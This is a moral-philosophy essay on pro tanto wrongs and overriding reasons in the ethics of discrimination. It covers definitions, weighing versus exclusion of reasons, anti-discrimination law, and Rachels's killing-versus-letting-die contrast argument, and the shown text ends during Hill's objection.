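# Pro tanto wrongs and overriding reasons in the ethics of discrimination

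## What is a pro tanto wrong, and what counts as discrimination?

The ethics of discrimination is the branch of moral philosophy that studies what discrimination is, why it is wrong when it is wrong, and whether other considerations can ever make it acceptable. The field is young. Sophia Moreau, one of its leading writers, remarked in 2010 that few philosophers had written on the topic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry places most of the field's growth in the years since 2015. Much of the argument relies on an older distinction in moral philosophy between a feature that counts against an act and the verdict on the act as a whole.

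Hiring shows why the distinction matters. In *The Injustice of Discrimination*, Knight imagines two groups. Each member of Advantaged has ten units of resources and ten of welfare, while each member of Disadvantaged has one of each. Nothing justifies the gap, since members of both groups have made the same choices and any property rights they have were violated to Advantaged's benefit. The law lets an employer give some jobs to Disadvantaged applicants over better-qualified Advantaged ones, and doing so narrows the gap and raises total resources and welfare. Knight finds it very hard to see any basis for refusing. Real affirmative action policies divide people sharply, and he attributes this largely to uncertainty about facts, such as how deep the disadvantage is and how well the policy corrects it.

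That diagnosis may be too optimistic. An opponent can grant every fact in the example and still object that the rejected applicant was better qualified and lost the job because of the group he belongs to. A supporter might deny that this counts against the policy at all, or she might concede that it does but hold that the policy does enough good to be permissible anyway. If she concedes the point, she treats the preference as a *pro tanto wrong*, a feature that counts against an act with real moral weight but that other considerations can outweigh. Her verdict that the policy is permissible is then made *all things considered*, taking every relevant reason into account. An *overriding reason* is one strong enough to make the policy permissible even though something still counts against it.

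### Defining discrimination

Both parties need a way of describing the policy that does not settle their dispute in advance. Thomsen, in *No Disrespect*, offers one, loosely adapted from the work of the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. An agent discriminates against people with a property P if and only if:

1. she treats them differently from the way she treats, or would treat, people without P;
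2. her treatment of them is disadvantageous by comparison;
3. the fact that they have P, or her belief that they do, suitably explains the difference.

The words "or would treat" cover cases where the better-treated person is hypothetical. In *Discrimination*, Gardner imagines a Robinson Crusoe who refuses to work with Friday, the only other person on the island, because Friday is black. Nobody on the island gets better treatment than Friday, but Crusoe still discriminates against him because he would have worked with a white man in Friday's place. In British law, the Equality Act 2010 likewise refers to how someone "treats or would treat others". The disadvantage also need not leave the person worse off overall. Gardner points out that an applicant rejected by a failing business may be lucky, but he has still missed out on a job.

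Thomsen's definition covers only direct discrimination, in which the agent treats people differently because of the trait in question. It excludes what philosophers call indirect discrimination, in which a rule applies to everyone but disadvantages one group more, such as a high-school diploma requirement where a smaller share of Black people than white people have finished high school. The definition is also descriptive, meaning that it contains no moral terms, so it covers both the employer who fires a woman because he dislikes women and the employer who prefers Disadvantaged applicants to better-qualified Advantaged ones. Calling both of them discriminators leaves open whether both act wrongly.

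Some philosophers think a definition like this covers too much, because it puts no limit on P. Under it, a restaurateur who turns away Scorpios discriminates, and so does someone who holds it against people that they were born in pink hospitals (Richard Arneson's example). Lippert-Rasmussen himself requires the trait to be socially salient, meaning that it shapes how people deal with one another across many areas of life, as race and sex do but star signs do not. A stricter proposal is to count only traits that mark out disadvantaged groups.

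These proposals give different results in the hiring example. If group membership matters across social life there, as it presumably does, an employer can discriminate against an Advantaged applicant under the salience test. Under the group-disadvantage test, nothing the employer does to him counts as discrimination. That fits the common thought that the word is about women or racial minorities, not sex or race in general. But the test also seems to count a university's preference for more intelligent applicants as discrimination, because low intelligence is associated with poverty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this accusation sounds odd.

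Other writers go further and make wrongness part of the meaning of "discrimination". Thomas Hill defines discrimination as necessarily impermissible, and Knight reads Judith Jarvis Thomson and Moreau as using the term so that it implies injustice. Lippert-Rasmussen has also proposed an intermediate definition, on which an act counts as discrimination only if it belongs to a widespread pattern of similar acts, and this makes it harmful or disrespectful. The label is then "a good, but fallible, indicator of moral wrongness".

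If discrimination is wrong by definition, "permissible discrimination" is a contradiction in terms. We can't ask when discrimination is permissible, only whether an act was discrimination, and to answer that we must already know whether it was wrong. Knight thinks much of the apparent disagreement is verbal. Writers who define discrimination as wrong do not usually object to preferences for disadvantaged groups, but they call them "affirmative action" rather than discrimination. They may agree completely with Knight about what an employer may do, even though they ask whether a case is discrimination at all and Knight asks whether it is just or unjust discrimination.

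The word "discriminatory" usually carries disapproval, but Gardner suggests that this may come from how people use it rather than from what it means. He compares it to "democratic", which most people now use as praise. Someone who says that democracy has no redeeming features may be a poor judge of political systems, but he understands the word. Similarly, someone who sees nothing bad in discrimination may be a moral imbecile (Gardner's phrase), but he is still talking about discrimination.

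This seems right, and it favours the descriptive definition, but people still disagree about whether there is always a reason against an act that meets the three conditions. Gardner holds that discriminating *against* someone always calls for justification, because the disadvantage to that person is already a reason not to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry denies that an act is pro tanto wrong simply because it fits the generic definition, and says that a theory may be flawed if it implies otherwise.

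The gap is narrower than it looks, because Gardner's reason is the disadvantage itself, and every unsuccessful applicant suffers that, including those rejected for lack of skill. If two candidates apply for one job, one of them will lose out under any policy. So one can accept Gardner's point and still ask whether rejecting a person *because of his group* gives a further reason against the rejection. Most of the philosophical argument about discrimination concerns that question.

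### From prima facie duties to pro tanto reasons

"Pro tanto" is Latin for "to that extent". According to Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality* (1989) defines a pro tanto reason as one that has genuine weight but can in principle be outweighed by countervailing considerations. An act can therefore be permissible, or even required, when there is a pro tanto reason against it.

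The idea of a pro tanto wrong is older than the phrase. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) asked what we should do when duties conflict. Suppose I have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. Kant, as Ross read him, allowed no exception to the duty to keep promises, even to relieve distress. Utilitarians of the time, such as G. E. Moore, said I should do whatever produces the most good, so the promise has no force of its own.

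Ross thought that both views misdescribe the situation. I have a duty to keep my word and a duty to relieve distress, and here the second is "more of a duty". He argued that the act tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise and tends to be right because it relieves distress, and that whether it is wrong in the end depends on all its elements together. He called the tendency a "prima facie duty" and the final result "duty proper".

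Ross apologised for the term "prima facie duty" as soon as he had introduced it. Strictly, he said, a prima facie duty is not a kind of duty but something "related in a special way to duty". The phrase "prima facie" has caused more trouble, because it means "at first sight" and so suggests an appearance that closer inspection may dispel. But Ross was describing an objective fact about one element of the situation, and he insisted that someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to relieve distress never stops recognising the duty to keep it. Dabbagh (2018), in *The Problem of Explanation and Reason-Giving Account of pro tanto Duties*, cites Brad Hooker's remark that "pro tanto" is less misleading, because the point is that other considerations can override the duty, not that the duty may be an illusion.

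The hiring example shows the difference. If the employer's preference is only prima facie wrong in the ordinary sense, it looked objectionable until we learned about the background injustice, but the rejected applicant never had a complaint. If it is pro tanto wrong, he has a real complaint that is outweighed.

A circumstance can also defeat a complaint by removing its force as a reason, rather than by outweighing it. Such a circumstance is a *disabler*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* entry gives the example of a coerced promise, where the coercion may stop the promise from being a reason to do anything. Someone who thinks the history of the two groups gives the rejected Advantaged applicant no complaint at all is treating that history as a disabler, while someone who thinks the history outweighs his genuine complaint is treating it as an overriding reason.

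Some philosophers use "pro tanto" more strictly. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, reserve the term for reasons that always count in favour of a given verdict, though perhaps not always decisively. Eriksson (1991), discussing Kagan in Swedish, likewise describes a pro tanto reason in Kagan's terminology as one that is always in force. But a feature can have real weight in one case without having weight in every case. Enjoyment, for example, is normally a reason to do something, yet many people think that a sadist's enjoyment of cruelty counts for nothing. From here on, "pro tanto wrong" requires only real weight in the case at hand. This definition leaves open whether selecting people by race or sex always counts against an act.

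### Bad in one respect, wrong, blameworthy

Writers on discrimination use moral terms in different ways, which can mislead readers. When Thomsen calls an act of discrimination "morally bad", he means only that there is a pro tanto reason against it, and he notes that such an act need not be wrong all things considered. In ordinary speech, "morally bad" sounds like a final judgement. It is safer to call such an act "bad in one respect" and to keep "wrong", used without qualification, for acts that are wrong all things considered.

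Whether a person is to blame is a separate question from whether the act was wrong. Ross imagined someone who reasonably believes, on the information he has, that act A is his duty, when full knowledge would have shown him that it was act B. Ross thought that B was the right act, but that the person is not to blame for doing A. Unconscious bias may similarly separate wrongness from blame in cases of discrimination. An employer who fires a woman because of a bias he does not know he has, and would disown, still seems to discriminate against her, but many people would hold him less responsible than an employer who acts on open contempt.

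Cases where the attitude is bad but the act does no damage are harder to judge. Knight describes two people stranded on an island. One has two coconuts and gives one to the other because they belong to the same group. He would have kept both if the other person had belonged to a different group, but nobody from any other group is there. Knight allows that the giver's intentions may be in some sense wrong, but he finds it hard to identify any wrongdoing, at least if the giver is not to blame for his attitudes. Others will still feel that something is amiss, and they can at least use the vocabulary to say whether they object to the gift or to the giver.

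### Two senses of "moral status"

The phrase *moral status* also has two separate uses. In Kagan's argument about comparing cases, an act's moral status is whether it is required, permitted or wrong, or how wrong it is. Kagan uses "governing function" for the rule, whatever it turns out to be, that determines this status from all the act's morally relevant factors. Dabbagh uses *moral status* in the same way when he writes that Ross's principles determine the moral status of actions.

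Much writing on discrimination uses "moral status" to mean how much the interests of a person or animal count. Philosophers ask, for example, whether a racist believes that his victims have lower moral status, or whether animals have the same moral status as human beings. Thomsen notes a division between the Kantian view, that all persons and only persons have equal status, and the view that status can vary and extend beyond persons. Using the phrase for acts as well would produce confusing sentences, such as "a false belief about moral status changes the moral status of what the believer does." From here on, "moral status" refers to acts, and *moral standing* refers to how much a being's interests count.

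### Harm and disrespect

Two explanations of what counts against discrimination dominate the literature. The *harm account* holds that discrimination is wrong when and because it makes people worse off. Some versions focus on harm to the particular victim, others on the cumulative harm that many small acts do to groups that are already badly off.

The *disrespect account* holds that discrimination is wrong when and because it fails to give people the respect they are due. In a 1992 paper, Larry Alexander argued that the disrespect lies in falsely judging the victim to have lesser moral worth, a position he has since given up. Benjamin Eidelson's 2015 version doesn't require this belief. It is enough that the discriminator fails to give the victim's interests the weight they deserve.

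Either account can serve as an account of pro tanto wrongs, since an act that is permissible all things considered may still involve harm or disrespect. The two accounts are also compatible. Thomsen observes that even those who favour the disrespect account tend to accept that discrimination can be bad because of the harm it causes. But they hold that other things can count against it too.

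## How can discrimination be wrong in one respect and still permissible?

A common answer is that whether an act is permissible depends on how the weight of the reasons for it compares with the weight of the reasons against it. Richard Arneson applies this to discrimination in a 2013 passage that Thomsen quotes, writing that the features that make discrimination wrong "can be outweighed by countervailing factors" and that the verdict on a given act "depends on the overall balance of considerations". On this view, the verdict can change even though the reason against the act has not weakened.

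### A refuge that hires only women

Take a refuge for women who have escaped violent partners. It hires only women, and it turns down a well-qualified man because he is a man, so it meets all three of Thomsen's conditions for discriminating against him. Say that the reason against rejecting him for his sex has a strength of 4. What the refuge gains by keeping men out depends on the job. (The numbers are only an illustration. Nobody has a scale that would deliver them.)

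| Job | Gain from hiring only women | Reason against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night support worker | 10 | 4 | Permissible |
| Receptionist | 4 | 4 | Permissible, but only just |
| Bookkeeper working from another building | 1 | 4 | Wrong |

The man's complaint is equally strong for all three jobs. The refuge may reject him for the night job because many residents would be too frightened to stay with a man on duty. It may not reject him for the bookkeeping job, because the residents would never meet him.

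Reserving the receptionist's job for women is permissible because of a rule that Gardner defends. Under this rule, an act is justified if the reasons against it do not outweigh the reasons for it. When the reasons on each side are equally strong, reasonable people could choose either option, so the refuge may reserve the job for women or open it to everyone.

Gardner adds that an act is justified only if the agent does it for one of the undefeated reasons in its favour. He imagines a woman who stabs her former husband out of hatred, not knowing that he was about to stab her. Self-defence would have justified her, but it was not her reason. Similarly, a manager who keeps men out of the night job because he thinks men are no good at caring does something justifiable, but he is not justified in doing it. Other philosophers would say that he acts permissibly for a bad reason.

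The table also assumes that any benefit above 4 is enough. Many people think rights are harder to override than that. Arneson (2006) works within such a morality in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, though he says it is not the one he would ultimately endorse. Under it, an act that infringes someone's right is wrong unless every alternative would violate weightier rights, or unless respecting the right would bring excessively great losses to other people.

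Suppose the man has a right not to lose a job because of his sex, and suppose a benefit must be three times as strong as the reason against the rule to override it. That reason has a strength of 4, so the benefit must be at least 12, and even the benefit in the night job case is too small. A benefit of 15 would be enough, perhaps because the refuge would otherwise stand empty. So someone who believes in rights can still accept that the refuge's rule is sometimes permissible, but will require a larger benefit. Both calculations assume that the reason against the rule has a strength of 4 whatever else is true, which Kagan's argument about the additive fallacy puts in doubt.

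### Outweighed, disabled or never there

People can agree that the refuge may turn the man away without agreeing that anything was outweighed. Some will say that losing a job because of one's sex normally counts against the employer's decision, but not here, because part of the job is being someone the residents can bear to have near them. They treat the setting as a disabler, meaning that it removes the usual reason against the decision, so the residents' needs have nothing to outweigh.

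Others will say that there was never any such reason, as Arneson did in 2006. He held that discrimination is wrong in itself only when it comes from unwarranted hostility or from prejudice, meaning beliefs formed in a culpably careless or biased way. He says that selection by race or sex that has neither source is morally innocent, not "only slightly wrong". It can still become wrong because of bad consequences.

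An opponent might reply that the man had a right to the job because he was the best candidate, but Arneson denies that there is any such right. He imagines a doughnut-shop owner who announces that he will hire by whim, and thinks the better-qualified applicants who lose out have no moral complaint.

These explanations can give different verdicts when the facts change. Suppose the refuge becomes an ordinary hostel for both sexes but keeps its rule out of habit. If the residents' needs used to outweigh the man's complaint, they no longer do, and the rule is now wrong. If the refuge setting used to disable his complaint, the complaint now has force again, and the rule is also wrong. But if nothing ever counted against the rule, habit alone does not make it wrong, and Arneson would need evidence of prejudice, hostility or bad consequences to condemn it.

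To tell an outweighed complaint from a disabled one, we have to look at what is left over in the original refuge case. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise should feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and should somehow make it up to the person he let down. Similarly, if the man's complaint is outweighed, it seems he can still say that he lost the job because he is a man and that this matters, and the refuge should admit it.

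It is less clear how much more the rejected applicant is owed. Regret is appropriate, but an apology is awkward, because people usually apologise for acting wrongly, and the refuge did not. Full compensation for lost wages would be too much, since he lost only a chance at the job, but a frank explanation or help finding work elsewhere would be reasonable. If his complaint is disabled, or never existed, he is owed no more than any other unsuccessful applicant.

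Hellman (2020), in *Moreau’s Pluralism about Discrimination*, discusses a real case with a remainder of this kind, taken from Moreau's book *Faces of Inequality*. Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, earned his living from "dwarf tossing", a nightclub entertainment in which customers threw him onto an air bed. The authorities banned it, and he complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which treated the matter as one of dignity. Moreau thinks dignity is too vague to help, because one can say that the ban protects it or offends it.

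Moreau prefers to set out the considerations on each side. The entertainment may stigmatise people with dwarfism and encourage others to see them as objects. But the ban shuts Wackenheim out of work, which she classes as a basic good, and to that extent it discriminates against him. She concludes that the ban may be justified all things considered, but that he still has "a residual moral objection" to it.

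Hellman counts this as a strength of Moreau's theory, but one of her doubts about it affects the example. Moreau's leading case of denying people a basic good is the lack of safe drinking water in remote Indigenous communities in Canada. Hellman suspects that this failure is discrimination because of the stigma it carries in Canadian society, not because of the lack of water itself. If she is right, Wackenheim could still complain that he has lost his living, but perhaps not that anyone has discriminated against him, since a ban meant to reduce stigma need not demean him.

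What remains also depends on what made the act wrong. A harm is still a harm when something outweighs it, but disrespect is different. Thomsen examines the proposal that discrimination is disrespectful whenever it goes against reasons that arise from the victim's moral standing. He objects that it would be strange to call an agent disrespectful if she is aware of those reasons, gives them exactly the weight they deserve, and correctly concludes that other reasons are stronger. It follows that a refuge that takes the man's interests seriously before rejecting him has shown no disrespect that could be outweighed. Defenders of the disrespect account may therefore have to put many cases of permissible discrimination in the "never there" group, unless they can say what disrespect remains after an honest weighing.

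The difference also matters in practice. If the man's complaint has real weight, the refuge has a reason to look for a way of protecting its residents that excludes fewer men. Suppose a single rule reserves all three jobs for women, with total gains of 15 and total complaints of 12. The refuge should still drop the bookkeeping part of the rule, which has gains of 1 and complaints of 4, and keep the rest. If the man has no complaint, the refuge may still open the bookkeeping job to men to get a better bookkeeper, but it owes nothing to the men it would otherwise exclude.

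### Reasons that may not count

Gardner thinks that reasons can be defeated in ways other than being outweighed. Some reasons are *excluded*, meaning that the agent must not act on them, however weighty they are. He takes the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and illustrates it with promising. Once I have promised to do something, I must not act on certain reasons for not doing it. Unlike a disabled reason, an excluded reason still counts in favour of the act, even though the agent must not act on it.

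Gardner's example is a gym owner whose members dislike foreigners. The owner thinks his members are ignorant and would prefer a more mixed clientele. But if he admits foreigners, the members will leave, there are not enough decent people nearby to replace them, and the gym will close. Closure would not help anyone, including the foreigners. Gardner accepts that the owner has predicted these consequences correctly and has a genuine reason to turn foreigners away, which derives from other people's prejudice. If only the weight of his reasons mattered, the owner might well be justified.

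In another of Gardner's examples, an employer has two equally excellent candidates, a man and a young woman. He knows from official statistics that women at her stage are more likely than men to take a long childcare break within three years, which would cost him money. He gives this very little weight, but a very small reason can decide the matter when all else is equal. Gardner thinks that this employer, too, has the reason he thinks he has.

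This example is a weaker objection to the weighing view than the gym example. A defender of weighing can reply that all else was not equal, since the fact that the woman would be rejected because of her sex was itself a reason against rejecting her, and it outweighed the expected cost of a career break. The gym example is harder to answer because Gardner can raise the stakes until they outweigh any complaint that isn't absolute.

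Gardner argues for excluding even good reasons to discriminate because discrimination reinforces itself. Friends and relatives assume that mothers will stay at home, so mothers take long breaks from work, and employers then have a real reason to avoid young women or to give them less important work. The women earn less as a result, and their partners can then say that the lower earner should stop working. No single employer can break this cycle, but a duty that binds everyone might, provided it stops people from acting on the reasons that the cycle produces.

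Gardner concludes that most discrimination of this sort is wrongful only where law or social custom recognises the duty. This is hard to accept because it implies that, before any such law or custom existed, the gym owner would have added to foreigners' disadvantages without acting wrongfully towards them. Gardner softens the point by allowing that acts expressing racist or sexist contempt may be wrong without any rule against them, and that legislators may already have had a duty to introduce such a law.

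### When customers prefer staff of one race

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry describes a restaurant owner who would lose customers if he hired people of a certain race. Suppose the reason against refusing a Black applicant has a strength of 4, and the profits the owner would lose by hiring him give a reason for refusing with a strength of 2. Refusing him is wrong. Now suppose the customers are more racist, so the owner would lose more profit and the reason for refusing has a strength of 10. If we only compare the numbers, refusing him becomes permissible because the customers are more racist.

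A defender of weighing can answer that 4 was the wrong number to keep. Where customers are more racist, the applicant probably meets the same refusal everywhere, and each employer who gives in helps keep the system going. Arneson says something like this about an employer in the segregated American South who has no prejudice of his own but refuses to hire Black people for skilled jobs because customers will reward him for it. He could defy the custom with little risk. Arneson thinks the employer acts wrongly because he helps maintain a vicious caste system.

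But the harm done by one more refusal may not grow as fast as the money at stake, and for small businesses in very prejudiced towns it probably would not.

Exclusion is a simpler explanation of why most people would condemn the owner without first looking at the restaurant's accounts. It also allows that the lost profits are real and important, as they would be if the restaurant were about to close and lay off its staff.

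The idea that some reasons must be excluded is harder to defend when the stakes are of another kind, such as a person's physical safety. Gardner mentions a bus driver in 1950s Alabama who sends a Black passenger to the back of the bus because a confrontation is turning violent. If the driver does this to save the passenger from a beating, it seems wrong to say that the driver must disregard the danger.

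On Gardner's theory, a duty excludes some or all of the opposing reasons, so a duty not to discriminate might exclude profit and customers' comfort but not physical danger. This brings the exclusion and weighing views closer together, since we would weigh the reasons that aren't excluded. People could still disagree about which reasons to exclude. A restaurant owner facing bankruptcy, for example, will want to know why saving his staff's jobs is excluded.

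The refuge residents' wish to have only women around them is also a kind of customer preference, so why is it allowed when the diners' wishes are excluded? Gardner's account suggests that reasons are excluded to break patterns of discrimination that leave a group badly off, and the refuge's rule does very little to create such a pattern for men. The residents' wish also comes from what particular men did to them and not from contempt, but that alone would not justify allowing it, because somebody might fear a racial group for similar reasons.

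### How the law allows for justification

Anti-discrimination law uses both devices. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, an employer accused of direct discrimination because of race or sex has no general defence, so he cannot argue that the benefits were large enough. The main exception at work covers jobs that genuinely require a certain characteristic, and applying the requirement must be a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A women's refuge would rely on this exception to hire only women as night staff, but it would struggle to use it for a bookkeeper. There are also exceptions for religious posts such as the clergy, and employers accused of direct age discrimination do have a general defence of justification.

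European Union directives take a similar approach. They allow a difference of treatment where a characteristic is a "genuine and determining occupational requirement". In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer's wish not to be served by a woman wearing an Islamic headscarf could not be such a requirement. The court did not ask how much business the employer stood to lose, so its reasoning is closer to Gardner's exclusion than to weighing.

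The rules on indirect discrimination work differently. An employer can defend a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Broadly, the aim must be proper, the rule must actually serve it, any less harmful rule must be less effective, and the benefit must be great enough to justify the burden. If the rejected man's complaint has weight, the refuge has to look for a less harmful rule too.

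In the best-known case, which Lippert-Rasmussen describes in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, the American energy company Duke Power required a high-school education and a satisfactory aptitude test score for certain jobs. Black applicants had long gone to segregated schools and failed these requirements much more often than white applicants. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against the company because satisfactory work did not depend on either requirement. Duke Power therefore had almost no justification to weigh against the disadvantage to Black applicants.

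Law and moral theory differ on how to describe a rule that passes the proportionality test. Suppose a fire department employs nobody under 5 feet 10 inches, and this height is a genuine standard of fitness for the work. The rule excludes more women than men. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, some people would say that the rule is not indirect discrimination, since public safety outweighs the disadvantage, while others would say that it is justified indirect discrimination. The Equality Act takes the first view, because it counts a rule as indirect discrimination only if the employer cannot show that it is proportionate. With the weighing built into the definition, a short woman who wanted to be a firefighter has no legal name for any complaint she still has.

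Direct discrimination does not have to be unjustified to count as discrimination. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a country with a conservative, sexist majority that will fall into civil war unless the established church refuses to appoint women to religious offices. Avoiding war matters more than equality in church appointments, so the church should refuse them, but it still directly discriminates against them. If a neutral rule had kept the women out for the same reason, it would not count as discrimination at all.

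### Is indirect discrimination unjust in itself?

Lippert-Rasmussen goes further and argues that even a rule that meets the definition of indirect discrimination is not necessarily unjust. His definition, like the Equality Act's, covers only rules whose disadvantages are disproportionate. He has three objections to treating such rules as unjust in themselves.

A disadvantage in one area may not be a disadvantage overall. Suppose language tests keep many immigrants out of humanities faculties, so they study law, medicine and engineering instead and end up with better lives than everyone else. The tests disadvantage them in humanities admissions, but if justice concerns how well people's lives go as a whole, it is hard to say that the tests are unjust to immigrants.

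Another concerns averages. Lippert-Rasmussen compares two rules that give men and women these amounts of benefit:

| | Best-off 5% of men | Other men | Average for men | Best-off 5% of women | Other women | Average for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule I | 490 | 90 | 110 | 130 | 110 | 111 |
| Rule II | 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Rule II is worse for men on average, so it looks like indirect discrimination against them. Yet 95 per cent of men do better under it, and only the most privileged men lose. Lippert-Rasmussen also claims that it reduces the inequality between most men and most women. This is doubtful, since on his figures the gap between them is 20 under both rules, but the example does not depend on it. If badly off individuals matter most, a rule can be fairer even though it is worse for a group on average.

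His remaining objection adapts a familiar argument against equality. A company that hires purely on merit takes on 400 English speakers and 200 Spanish speakers, although the two groups are equally large. If it insists on equal numbers, it becomes less competitive and hires only 180 of each. The merit policy may indirectly discriminate against Spanish speakers if the test is the gap between the groups, but ending it means the company hires 20 fewer of them.

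In an extreme case, one ethnic group has 150 units of benefit and another has 120 under indirect discrimination, while everybody would have 100 without it. The levelling-down objection is that this inequality does not seem unjust to the worse-off group, since nobody would gain from removing it. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that indirect discrimination is unjust in itself only if justice requires strict equality. He does not think the objection is decisive, because some egalitarians accept that levelling down is better in one respect but worse overall.

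These arguments are aimed at the claim that indirect discrimination is unjust *as such*, and the first two seem strong against it. They do not show that most actual cases are harmless. Lippert-Rasmussen allows that disadvantages may tend to cluster, in which case a political reformer can often ignore his examples. He also thinks direct discrimination is more plausibly unjust in itself, because it may involve unfair treatment or objectionable attitudes.

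The Duke Power case illustrates a narrower reason against some neutral rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hellman proposes that indirect discrimination can *compound* an earlier injustice. Segregated schools had already wronged the company's Black applicants, and the education requirement turned that wrong into a further disadvantage. This gave Duke Power a reason against the requirement. The humanities faculties in Lippert-Rasmussen's example seem to lack such a reason, at least if nobody had wronged the immigrants in their schooling. Duke Power's reason is an ordinary one, so a strong enough need for the qualification could outweigh it.

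Arneson instead argues that what matters is the burden on individuals, whatever their colour, and that a rule's uneven effect on racial groups does not in itself count against it. He discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which people who merely prefer not to be in a racial minority in their neighbourhood end up sharply segregated. Suppose that Black children are poorer and lose a great deal by growing up apart from richer and better-educated families, while white children gain little or nothing from the separation. Arneson thinks the state may then forbid racial discrimination in selling and renting homes, even if no individual buyer or tenant has done anything wrong.

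## What is the contrast strategy?

The verdict that the refuge may hire only women for the night job would be the same whether the rejected man's complaint was outweighed, disabled or never there, so we can't tell from it whether his sex counts against turning him away. Philosophers therefore often compare two cases that differ only in the feature they are interested in, and ask whether the moral verdict changes. This is the *contrast strategy*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the name to Shelly Kagan, but the pair of cases that made the method famous is older than the name and comes from medical ethics.

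### Smith and Jones

In 1973 the American Medical Association condemned mercy killing but allowed patients and their families to stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent. *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels 1975) criticizes this doctrine. Rachels described a man dying of throat cancer, in pain that doctors can no longer relieve, who asks for an end to it. Under the doctrine, his doctor may withhold treatment but may not give a lethal injection, although the man may suffer longer without the injection. Rachels thought many people accept this because they believe killing is worse than letting die. To test that belief, he looked for two cases that are alike except that one involves killing and the other letting die.

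Smith will inherit a large sum if his six-year-old cousin dies. One evening he creeps into the bathroom, drowns the child in the bath and makes the death look like an accident. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he comes in, the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones is delighted. He stands ready to push the child's head back under if needed, but the child drowns without Jones touching him.

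Rachels thinks that Jones behaved no better than Smith. Both men acted for money and both wanted the child dead. If letting die were less bad in itself than killing, then "I didn't kill him; I only let him die" would be at least a weak defence, and Rachels thinks it is no defence at all. He grants that doctors are not greedy and do not deal with healthy children, but he says "the point is the same in these cases". In his view, a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for humane reasons.

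Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Smith's case and Jones's case are exactly alike, except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's.
3. So, in this pair, the difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference.
4. If that difference makes no moral difference in one matched pair, it makes none in any matched pair.
5. So killing is never worse in itself than letting die.

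Rachels argues for the first two steps and never states the fourth, but his conclusion about doctors depends on it. When Brown (2020) summarises the argument in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, he states this step explicitly: if the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter for the two cousins, it can't matter in euthanasia either. Perrett (1996) defends the same inference in *Killing, letting die and the bare difference argument*. The conclusion is called the Equivalence Thesis, which Rachels explains in *Killing and letting die* (2001) as the claim that killing and letting die are equally bad.

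Rachels argues that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, but he accepts that most actual killings are worse than most actual cases of letting die. Murderers usually have vile motives, while the people we hear about who let someone die are usually doctors acting humanely. He thinks this is how we learn to see killing as worse, and that the moral difference comes entirely from the motives.

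### Two ways to use a pair

People use matched pairs in two ways. In the *positive use*, they find a pair whose cases differ morally and conclude that the factor matters somewhere. In the *negative use*, which is Rachels's, they find a pair whose cases do not differ morally and conclude that the factor matters nowhere.

The logic of the two is not symmetrical. Let *p* stand for any matched pair, and let D(*p*) mean that the two cases in *p* differ in moral status. The positive use goes from one example to a claim that there is an example:

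- D(*a*), for a particular pair *a*.
- So there is some *p* such that D(*p*).

The negative use goes from one example to a claim about every pair:

- Not D(*b*), for a particular pair *b*.
- So, for every *p*, not D(*p*).

The first inference is valid as it stands and the second is not. One man who snores proves that some men snore, but one man who sleeps quietly proves nothing about the others. To make the second inference valid we have to add a premise that links all the pairs:

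- If D(*p*) for some *p*, then D(*p*) for every *p*.

Given this premise, one pair of cases without a difference is enough to show that no pair has one. The premise is called the *ubiquity thesis*, and Kagan rejects it. Step 4 of Rachels's argument is the contrapositive of this thesis.

The positive use needs only the much weaker assumption that two cases cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. If the only other difference is that one involves killing, the killing must account for the moral difference. But the conclusion is also weaker, because a pair in which killing is worse does not show that killing is worse in every pair unless we also assume the ubiquity thesis. One such pair is still enough to refute Rachels, who concludes that killing is *never* worse in itself.

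### What a fair comparison requires

Both uses depend on a fair comparison, in which one factor varies and everything else that matters morally stays the same. If something else varies in a positive pair, that other factor may produce the difference. In a negative pair, it may hide a difference, because killing could make Smith worse while some other feature makes Jones worse by the same amount.

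A fair comparison also requires the reader's judgment to respond only to the factor being tested. This is hard to ensure with Smith and Jones because both are so wicked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Richard Trammell objected in 1975 that the men's malice may overwhelm our judgment, so that we would miss a real difference between killing and letting die.

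Frances Kamm looks for a moral difference between Rachels's Smith and Jones by asking whether we may kill either man if that would bring the child back to life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* entry, she thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Anyone who agrees accepts a moral difference between the men, although perhaps not the one Rachels was asking about, because how badly a man behaved is a separate question from what we may do to him to repair the damage.

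A comparison can also test the wrong thing. Warren Quinn holds that the distinction between doing and allowing harm mainly affects how much it takes to *justify* an act. His example is the right to keep people out of your home. The police can override that right more easily than an ordinary citizen can, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a citizen. So two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one is much harder to justify. Rachels compared two acts that nobody would try to justify, whereas the dispute about euthanasia is about which acts a patient's suffering can justify. This seems to me a more serious problem for his argument than Kamm's question, and it matters for any wrong that other reasons can override.

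### Hill's objection

Scott Hill argued in 2018 that Rachels's cases are not matched. Jones finds the child drowning, so he can kill him or let him die. Smith finds the child safe in the bath, so he can kill him but can't let him die, because nothing is threatening the child. The two men therefore differ in their options as well as in what they do.

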